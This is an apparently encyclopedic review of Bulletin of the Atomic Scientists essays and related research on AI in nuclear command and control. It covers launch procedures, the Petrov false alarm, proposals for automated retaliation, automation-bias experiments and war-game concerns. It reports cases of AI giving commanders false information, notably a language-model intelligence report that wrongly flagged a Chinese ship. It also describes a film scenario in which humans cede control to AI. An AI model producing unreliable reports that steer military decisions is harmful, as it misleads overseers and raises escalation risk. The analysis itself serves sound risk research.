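# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI in nuclear command and control

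## How nuclear command works and what the Bulletin has published about AI in it

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is an American magazine and website about man-made threats to humanity, especially nuclear war. Its founders in 1945 were Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1947 it introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. Since the late 2010s it has published essays and reporting on the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The term covers the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders.

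The essays give their authors' own views. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, the panel of experts that sets the Clock, speaks as a body only in the yearly Clock statement. Nearly every argument in the essays depends on what happens after a missile is launched and how few minutes that takes.

### From a missile launch to a launch order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the American sequence through an imagined Russian first strike. The paper comes from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists also founded in 1945.

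Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign of a missile attack, by detecting the heat of the rocket engines. Ground radars would then search for the missiles. American practice is to require evidence from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. The early-warning system consists of these satellites and radars, and the analysts who judge whether an attack is under way.

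Officers then hold a series of conference calls. In the first, they assess the sensor data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. Officers use a final conference to oversee sending any order. They can catch a false alarm partway through this sequence. In November 1979, a training tape fed false data showing a Soviet attack into the US warning center, and officers convened a threat assessment conference but did not go on to a missile attack conference.

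An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes from warning to impact. Submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles may leave only a few minutes. Detection and assessment use up part of that time before the president hears anything. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A military aide always stays near him with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and picks a prepared strike option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. No other official has to agree, and neither Congress nor the military can veto the order. Writers on the subject call this sole authority. Hays uses that phrase too, but a later passage of the paper follows an older official term,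 "National Command Authority", and says the secretary of defense shares the authority. The secretary is usually understood to advise the president without being able to block the order.

US plans allow the president to launch on warning of an attack, after the first detonations, or after the whole attack, and the government deliberately does not disclose which it favors. A president who trusts the country's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, has less reason to decide before the warheads land. Missile submarines are the most survivable part of the second-strike force.

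Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's command center turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it over several channels at once. Aircraft trailing long antennas transmit it by very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. Crews compare the message with sealed codes, two people must act together, and electronic locks on most warheads open only with the right code. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but missiles cannot be recalled after launch. People are therefore involved at every later step too, but they check whether the order is genuine, and none of them is assigned to check whether the warning behind it was true.

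### Where automation and AI stand in 2026

Computers have been part of this chain since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defense network processed radar data for American interceptors. By the 1970s, warning satellites automatically recognized the infrared signature of a missile plume. In February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop with 30 specialists, some of them from government, to establish what had changed since. According to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States uses "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow hand-written rules, in several parts of its nuclear forces. One use is to merge data from multiple command centers for early warning. The military was probably exploring machine learning, in which software finds patterns in training data. It was unclear whether the military was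 considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

Hays and the workshop together give roughly this picture:

| Step | Automation in use | AI under study or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software filters radar clutter and recognizes missile plumes | Better separation of missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight |
| Assessment | Rule-based programs merge data streams | Machine learning that combines many more satellites and radars |
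| Decision | Prepared war plans; no public sign of AI advice to the president | Models of an adversary's likely reactions; suggestions of less obvious options |
| Transmission | Several protected channels carry the same message | Automatic rerouting around jamming or cyberattack |
| Release of the weapon | Electronic locks check codes | Detection of anomalies in authentication |

Specialists worry most about the proposals for the decision step. These are examples of decision support, software that sorts information or suggests options to the person who decides. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. But General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also promised a human "in the loop"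 for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use, meaning that a person must take part before the system acts.

Workshop participants judged much of the US system too old to run modern AI. They saw this as a chance to set rules before the technology arrived. They knew of no official US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3, or for comparing it with a doctrine change that might gain the same extra minutes.

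A year later the Federation held a second roundtable with more than 60 people. The participants treated AI as already present in parts of NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorts the possible uses into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to the direction of forces. Participants thought research was less risky and the risk from decision support was potentially extreme. The two meetings differed slightly on early warning. The 2025 group counted it among the low-stakes uses, as long as it relied on rule-based software, while the 2026 group warned that using AI to merge warning data could raise the risk of an accidental error.

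The sensors may be part of the explanation. The military certifies its current infrared warning satellites for nuclear use through a strict process. It is now adding larger numbers of cheaper satellites, and Hays asks how much weight their lower-quality data should carry when a certified satellite's signal alone might be enough to wake the president. Software that combines the two kinds of data would set that weight before any officer sees the result.

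Later in 2026, outside groups described AI integration as further along. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, describes integration as under way and the safety frameworks as missing. Agahi (2026) is more measured in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writing that existing early-warning systems are semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. None of these sources provides an inventory of AI in nuclear systems. The military classifies its certification rules, and the FAS reports summarize unclassified discussions, so "already integrated" is the shared impression of well-informed people and is best supported for older, rule-based software.

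### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of 1983

Most of the Bulletin's essays on the subject rely on the example of one false alarm. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He could not launch anything himself.

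Petrov reported the alarm as false, mainly because he expected a real American attack to begin with a massive salvo, not five missiles. In later interviews he added that he did not fully trust the new system and that ground radars had shown nothing. He also admitted that his decision had been partly a guess, at about even odds. No missiles arrived. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds into the satellites' sensors.

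Nobody can know what would have happened if Petrov had believed the screens, because his report would have gone to commanders who had their own doubts and their own radars. The Bulletin's essayists tend to assume the result would have been nuclear war, or something close to it. The case does show that a warning system can report an attack with great confidence and be wrong, and that Petrov corrected it using knowledge the system did not contain. But his rule of thumb would have misled him if the United States had fired a small first salvo.

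### The Bulletin's essays and reporting

Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, draws the lesson that later contributors take up. The 2018 date refers to a repost by the Stanley Center, a US policy institute, in April of that year. The Bulletin published the original in September 2017 or later, since Kania quotes a remark Vladimir Putin made that month about AI and world power.

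Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, argues that having a person "notionally" in the loop is not enough. Another officer in Petrov's position might have trusted the warning system, and an officer today might be less willing to doubt it. Kania attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and cites examples from air defense. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kania, the ship's Aegis combat system had misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and the crew trusted the system too much. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents.

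The Vincennes supports Kania's argument less well than the Patriot cases do. The US Navy's own inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported a descent. That points to confusion and a poor display at least as much as to excessive trust in the system. The Patriot cases also differ from a nuclear decision, because air defense crews may have seconds to act and a president would have minutes.

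Kania considers a ban improbable and does not ask for one, and accepts that some kinds of combat will become too fast for direct human control. Kania instead proposes operators who understand where the algorithms fail, several independent ways of checking a machine's output against the facts, and something like a circuit breaker to stop runaway escalation in the violence or stakes of a conflict.

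The main pieces that followed, with the 2026 additions:

- **2018:** Andrew Lohn and Edward Geist on whether AI could undermine nuclear stability by making a country fear for its second strike.
- **2019:** Matt Field on a proposal for an American, AI-based counterpart to Dead Hand, the Soviet system built to order retaliation if the leadership had been destroyed.
- **2022:** Zachary Kallenborn on the dangers of giving an AI control of nuclear weapons.
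- **2023:** Peter Rautenbach on why a human in the loop may not make AI safe in nuclear systems.
- **2023:** an article on "Artificial Escalation", a short fictional film about AI in nuclear command.
- **2024:** Cameron Vega and Eliana Johns on teaching AI how to avoid nuclear war.
- **July 2026:** Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, on a declaration that Nobel laureates signed in Rome.
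- **October 2026:** Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, on how present-day AI could worsen human errors of judgment in a crisis.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has also published broader pieces on military AI, including an article by Ian Reynolds on the reliability of military AI in Iran, one by Owen Daniels and Andrew Imbrie on how governments can signal their intentions to avoid miscalculation, and an interview with the military technology expert Paul Scharre.

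On February 19, 2026, the Bulletin and the Outrider Foundation held a public online event, *Decision Time*, about how AI is being used in nuclear command, where the risks are greatest and what policies are possible. The speakers included Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president and a former State Department official, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, and Leah Walker of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The fourth speaker was Eduardo Sánchez Kiesslich, a Mexican diplomat who helped write a 2025 United Nations resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command.

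### What the Doomsday Clock statements say

In January 2024, with the Clock at 90 seconds to midnight, the Board wrote mainly about the sudden advance of generative AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024) calls the idea that AI might threaten human existence highly contested. The Board treated nuclear weapons as a special case, however, and Common Dreams' *With Doomsday Clock at 90 Seconds to Midnight, 'It's Time to Act'* (2024) quotes its warning that decisions to put AI in control of them could pose "a direct existential threat to humanity".

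The Board gave more detail in January 2025, when it moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight. In the Bulletin's *Closer than ever* (2025), it reasoned that AI can physically harm people only through a connected device or through human decisions. It was particularly concerned about a "possible future application to nuclear weapons". It noted that Russia, according to public statements, planned to bring AI into its nuclear command, and that the head of US Strategic Command had said AI could conceivably be used in decision support, with a human making the final decision.

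On January 27, 2026 the Board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. AI in nuclear command was a small part of the Board's case, alongside three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, a growing arms race, climate change and biological threats. The main passage on it, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), repeats the 2025 text's sentence about Strategic Command almost word for word but omits the one about Russia's plans. It adds a warning that heavy dependence on "black-box" systems, whose workings their users cannot inspect, could be a serious danger even with a human always in the loop. Kania had made much the same point in the Bulletin about eight years earlier. The nuclear section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), mentions military AI only in passing,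 as another field of rivalry between the great powers.

The Board's requests also became more specific. In 2025 it spoke generally of first agreeing on the areas, such as the military or biotechnology, where common rules for AI might apply. One of the four recommendations in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) is that the United States, Russia and China discuss guidelines on AI in their militaries, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems".

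## Who decides to launch: automated retaliation, human control and automation bias

By the time a president hears of a missile attack, machines and officers have already interpreted the sensor data, and only minutes remain to respond. Writers in the Bulletin and their critics disagree about who should decide. Two American deterrence specialists have proposed that a machine retaliate on orders the president gave in advance. Others expect leaders to keep the decision for themselves, whatever the technology offers. Several Bulletin contributors doubt that keeping a person in charge offers much protection, because that person can still just approve what the software has concluded.

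### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

The best-known case for automation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), published in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs. It starts from what Lowther and McGiffin call attack-time compression. In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles later cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin feared that hypersonic cruise missiles could leave six minutes, and that stealthy cruise missiles could knock out parts of the command system before anyone had made a decision.

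Their argument is about deterrence as much as speed. An adversary might be tempted to strike first if it thought it could kill the president or cut communications before an order went out, leaving nobody to fire the surviving American weapons. They wrote that the United States may therefore need an AI-based system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The software would detect the attack, select the approved response and send the order.

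The Soviet Dead Hand worked differently from the American proposal. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, its sensors looked for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), the Bulletin's report on the American proposal, mentions three officers in the bunker. They were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who has said that the system still functions.

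Dead Hand required a nuclear explosion before it could be set off, and people had to take the last step. The American system Lowther and McGiffin proposed would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat", so it could fire before anything had exploded. A false satellite alarm alone could therefore set it off, which was not possible with Dead Hand.

Field summarized the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, and other critics were harsher. *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019) replied that these critics had attacked a straw man. The original article listed AI as one of four options, along with a stronger second strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and placing missiles near adversaries' borders to push them into arms control talks. Lowther and McGiffin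 had also written that AI was "no panacea" and that the choice among the options was not their main concern. Field's description of the design is still accurate, because software would make the launch decision in the moment.

Lowther argues more persuasively that critics expect an AI to be perfect, while people make mistakes from stress, bias and groupthink. In Lowther's view, the world has avoided nuclear accidents through layers of checks, and an AI would need them too. That is reasonable, but Lowther does not explain which checks could be completed in six minutes, and shortage of time was the reason for automating.

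### Whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective

Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe, because carrying one out invites destruction in return. A computer does not account for that risk unless someone programs it to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore reasoned that a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might be more convincing, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

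They tested the idea on British respondents with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such a response. Each member of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

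| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 13 points higher | Slightly lower, not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation |

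The politicians' answers are odd, because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive backing down to a machine. The result comes from only 117 respondents and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

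The scenario also removed the hardest problem, proving that the system was switched on, by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a real government would struggle to prove this and would have a reason to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries never to build such a system. But they expect some states to be tempted, especially one that is losing a conventional war or fears a strike on its leadership.

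The experiment gives little direct support to Lowther and McGiffin, because it was about blackmail during an invasion and they wanted to deter a surprise attack on the United States. It does suggest that the absence of anyone who can reconsider makes an automated threat both frightening and dangerous.

### The objections to automated launch

Horowitz had criticized the American proposal in Field's report seven years earlier. Machine learning depends on large sets of examples, and no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would therefore learn what an attack looks like "entirely" from simulated data.

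Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, explains why simulations might mislead. Trained systems are often brittle, meaning a small change in their input can ruin their performance. Graduate students in California had trained a program that consistently won Atari video games, but it failed when they added one or two random pixels to the screen. A simulation contains only the variations its designers thought of. Rautenbach also notes that there are extensive records of launches of older missiles, so the objection is weaker for recognizing a launch. It is much stronger for judging whether the launch is part of an attack and for choosing a response.

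O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, points out that an adversary has every reason to make the data worse by feeding false information to American sensors before a crisis and attacking the sensors and communications links once fighting starts. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AI's success at the board game Go, but O'Brien replies that in Go both players can always see where the stones are.

*Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons* (Kallenborn, 2022) uses the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to argue against automated launch. If Stanislav Petrov had been a machine programmed to respond once the computer's confidence was high enough, the error "would have started a nuclear war". This is true of a machine that relies on one sensor, but a machine that also needed confirmation from ground radar would not have launched. The case for keeping a human in Petrov's role rests on false alarms that designers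 fail to foresee, including any caused by a fault that affects both kinds of sensor at once.

Horowitz also replied to Lowther and McGiffin that the United States does not need to hurry. A country with a secure second strike can accept some loss of warning time "because you always have the ability to retaliate". Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike comes only after a first one has landed and killed many Americans. But an automated launch would not prevent those deaths either, since missiles already in flight would still arrive. Their stronger argument is that an order might never reach the submarines. Lowther later wrote that both the peacetime communications network and the hardened backup might fail before a president could respond.

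O'Brien lists cheaper remedies for that, such as mobile command posts and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Submarines could also carry a "Letter of Last Resort", sealed instructions for use if the government is gone. The letter is also an order given in advance, but the officers would open it after the attack and could check whether the country had really been destroyed.

O'Brien also disputes that warning time is shrinking. Russia's Avangard, a glider that rides up on a missile and then maneuvers through the atmosphere, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary warhead. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) agrees that such gliders are not much faster, but warns that defenders detect them later, which could leave less than ten minutes. Both could be right, because infrared satellites should see the rocket that lifts the glider, while ground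 radars pick up the glider itself late in its flight. The president would mainly lose time to confirm the attack, not time to learn of it, and that is a poor reason to remove the people who confirm it.

### Why leaders might refuse to defer to a machine

An AI Frontiers essay argues that most of this debate is about something that will not happen, because leaders will not let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It gives technical reasons, including the lack of data and how easily opponents can fool AI systems, but relies more on political ones. Using nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life. People who rise to lead nuclear powers are confident in their own judgment, and they would hardly let a machine choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear strike. Authoritarian rulers guard such decisions even more closely. In China, launch authority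 rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party.

Voters would object too. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". According to AI Frontiers, armed forces also have little to gain, because they want AI for finding and hitting thousands of moving targets, while nuclear plans mostly cover large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, but this is limited evidence because a military would be unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

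This is a good argument that a president is unlikely to give up the launch decision. AI Frontiers still expects AI to make human leaders more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, deception and faster weapons.

The essay goes further and claims that leaders would not "blindly follow its advice contrary to their own judgment". But a leader's judgment in those minutes would depend largely on what the warning system had reported. AI Frontiers itself writes that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Some senior officers also seem keen on machine advice. In Futurism, the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider recalls combatant commanders, who lead major US commands, asking for someone to "tell me what the solution is" in a crisis, based on an AI's interpretation of war games. This is one person's recollection, and none of those commanders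 can order a nuclear launch, but they would be among the people advising a president.

In the survey of British politicians, the public thought automation would make an accidental launch more likely, by 13 points in the first sample, but members of Parliament saw no significant difference. If other politicians share that view, fear of accidents may restrain them less than AI Frontiers suggests.

### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

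The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that in practice "human in the loop" has meant both the people who verify and analyze reports from warning systems and the people who make the launch decision. AI Frontiers defends the human role in the launch decision, while the Bulletin's contributors worry mostly about the human role in checking warnings.

Rautenbach (2023) titled a Bulletin essay *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe*, and had given reasons for this view in an article the year before. The dangerous failure is a system that appears to work while giving wrong information to commanders who expect it to be reliable. Training can also build human prejudice into software, causing it to give too much weight to a rival's routine activity and report an attack that nobody has launched. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion has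 no way to notice the bias.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023) accompanies a short film made for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have put AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time. People take part in every decision but defer to the machine each time, and events run out of control. According to the article, the most realistic way for people to lose control of AI is to give it up "willingly under the illusion that they still have it", rather than to lose it to a rogue system or a malicious user, as people usually imagine.

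A film script cannot show that officers would behave like this, but the article offers a reason they might. To reject a recommendation, a person has to understand the context and how the system reached its answer. Even the designers of modern AI cannot fully explain how it reaches its answers, and an officer under stress is less likely to understand it.

Rautenbach does not want to keep AI out altogether, and thinks it could reduce errors that come from anger and fear. Rautenbach would give people more time to examine the software's output, either by giving up launch on warning or by taking land-based missiles off high alert. Lowther and McGiffin also thought there was too little time, but they wanted to take people out of the launch decision.

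### Experiments on automation bias

Most of the good experiments on whether people defer to automation come from aviation. Field describes pilots who told researchers they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but who trusted it in a simulator and afterwards reported supporting evidence that had not existed. The study appears to be *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which put pilots of modern airliners through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed.

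Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt personally responsible for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. This supports the optimists' view a little, since a warning officer presumably feels very responsible. However, the researchers noticed the pattern only after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible.

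*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives clearer numbers. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights containing 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

- On six events the aid stayed silent. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, and students without it missed 0.18.
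- On six others it recommended something the instruments contradicted. Students obeyed 3.92 times out of six on average, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed every time.
- Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with 89 correct responses against 84.

The participants followed the aid even though they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. In 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published similar evidence that US military officers can approve AI-enhanced technologies they do not trust.

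In nuclear warning, one wrong response can outweigh any number of right ones. The better overall score therefore counts in favor of automation but isn't enough to justify it, though it would be for most jobs.

Adding a second person may not do much to reduce automation bias. In further experiments with students and professional pilots, the bias persisted in two-person crews, as did the false memories of an engine fire, even after training to verify the automation's output. Training about automation bias itself did reduce the number of events that students missed. A group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, proposed that at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear force, but two people who read the same screen are not independent checks.

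The nearest thing to a test of Petrov's situation is a survey experiment from an undergraduate thesis. Its 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had 105 seconds per crisis to decide whether to launch a preemptive strike. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

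Of the participants whose AI had been right in all four earlier crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make one bad mistake earlier. A single failure seemed to restore skepticism, which suggests that showing people an AI's mistake could be an easy way to train them.

The groups were small, and the percentages correspond to roughly 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to authority. Real officers would have better training, but they might also have worked with a system for years without seeing it fail.

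Stein (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that experts who use even highly accurate automated systems verify less, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to catch an error when the automation fails. The paper draws on evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear settings. It is about safety regulation, not weapons, but if the finding carries over, a better detector could make the human check behind it worse.

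### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that human check. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Only about 9% of its alarms would be real, even though the detector seems very accurate.

The detector produces a false alarm about once every 27 years. The outcome depends on how many of these alarms the officers reject. The table is based on the assumption that the officers never reject a real attack.

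| False alarms that officers reject | How often one gets through | Share of accepted alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every 27 years | 9% |
| 50% | Every 55 years | 17% |
| 90% | Every 274 years | 50% |

If officers fail to catch a false alarm, a president would still have to act on it before it could start a war. Under full automation along the lines of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, it could start one without anyone acting on it.

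Suppose the military installs better software and the officers come to rely on it, so that they reject 50% of false alarms instead of 90%. Five times as many of the false alarms would get through, so the new software would have to produce a fifth as many as the old software to keep the risk the same.

The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on the political situation. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 per day, about 91% of alarms would be real. Officers would be right to take an alarm more seriously then, but they would also find a false one much harder to dismiss.

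### What the disagreement comes down to

Lowther and McGiffin disagree with the others about which failure to fear more, leaving a real attack unanswered or retaliating for an attack that never happened. No experiment can settle how to weigh these failures, but part of the dispute is factual. If enough submarines would survive, and a valid order would still reach them after the loss of Washington, a machine that launches within minutes adds very little. Exercises could test this by cutting communications the way an attack would, although a government would be unlikely to publish the results.

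AI Frontiers and Rautenbach disagree less than their titles suggest. AI Frontiers confidently predicts that a president would overrule a machine he disagreed with. Rautenbach doubts that the president, or the officers who brief him, would have any independent grounds for disagreeing. A fair test would give serving warning officers months of routine work with software that is nearly always right, then insert a few false alarms and simulated attacks without notice. It would compare these officers with colleagues who saw only the sensor data. It would also need to count both the false alarms each group accepted and the simulated attacks it dismissed, because officers who rejected every warning would have a perfect record on false alarms. Experiments so far have used students, airline pilots and survey volunteers, so none has measured these two rates for the officers who would be on duty.

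## Whether AI advice makes a nuclear crisis more or less dangerous

AI can influence a nuclear crisis through the information and advice it provides to leaders, even if no machine gains the authority to launch. Several writers in the Bulletin think this makes nuclear war more likely. Others think careful use would give leaders better warning and fewer reasons to fire early. Most of the direct evidence comes from war games in which language models, the software behind chatbots, play national leaders.

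### Fear for the second strike

*Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist 2018), one of the Bulletin's earliest essays on the subject, argues that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without controlling any weapons. A country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack depends on missiles and submarines that would survive largely because enemies cannot find them. Sensors and cameras are multiplying, and AI is getting better at combining their data to predict where the weapons are. A government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to use its weapons early. Lohn and Geist compare this to the Cold War, when each superpower sought the ability to disarm the other and came to fear a disarming attack itself.

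This could happen even if the tracking does not work. According to a World Economic Forum (2018) article on Geist's research, such a system might "convince an adversary that it is vulnerable", and the adversary would then look for any way to restore the balance.

The fear is best founded for countries with small arsenals. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of locating any one submarine. If the chances are independent, it would locate every submarine in a fleet of ten only 35% of the time, but both submarines in a fleet of two 81% of the time. A breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose the rest, so the attacker's real chance against the larger fleet could be higher than 35%. Lohn and Geist stress that nine countries now have nuclear weapons and that their rivalries overlap.

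### How AI could distort a leader's judgment

Slovic and Lin worry about how AI affects the thinking of the person who decides. They argue that existing AI could help start a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

One of the blind spots is psychic numbing. People feel strongly about a single victim, but their feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so 200,000 deaths may feel no worse than 100,000. In an earlier book chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) explain this by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Intuition works well when direct experience has trained it, but no current leader has experience of a nuclear war. Deliberate thinking can also fail, because unconscious attitudes may lead people to choices that violate their own values.

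*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) provides some evidence from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Psychic numbing and related biases increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose.

These experiments tested members of the public and did not involve AI. AI would plausibly make the problem worse, because planning software would probably present strike options as columns of estimated casualties, which turns the deaths into numbers to compare. But designers could make the software describe what a strike would do to a particular city, which might counteract the numbing.

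The argument about speed also depends on how people use the software. AI can shorten the time a government needs to interpret an enemy's move and prepare a response. If leaders use the saved minutes to think, the crisis slows down. If both sides respond sooner instead, neither gains time to think, and each may take the other's fast response as a sign of a planned attack.

Information overload is harder to avoid. A president with six minutes to decide cannot read more reports, so someone would have to condense them. If AI does this, it also determines which information is left out of what the president reads.

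### Errors that begin outside the nuclear system

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in 2025 that errors in systems outside NC3 can create false confidence within it. A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear command would not stop this, because nuclear commanders also rely on ordinary intelligence.

A recent incident shows how such an error could start. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN story that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

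Biddle's headline goes further than these facts, since boarding a ship is several steps short of war and even further from nuclear war. But the mistake led to military preparations even though a person was supervising the model. If the interception had gone ahead, officers on both sides would have interpreted the next ambiguous radar track under much greater tension.

This kind of error may be more likely than one inside the nuclear system. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it for planning and intelligence in recent operations in Iran.

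### The case for careful use

Two years earlier, Depp and Scharre (2024) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI could reduce nuclear risk if militaries used it well. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They expected the main benefits to be better early warning and second-strike forces that are harder to disable.

Lohn and Geist worry that AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, while Depp and Scharre want to strengthen that ability, so they disagree mainly about which uses of AI will advance faster. Software that finds submarines on patrol threatens another country's ability to retaliate, even if it was bought for defense, while software that detects missiles after launch does not.

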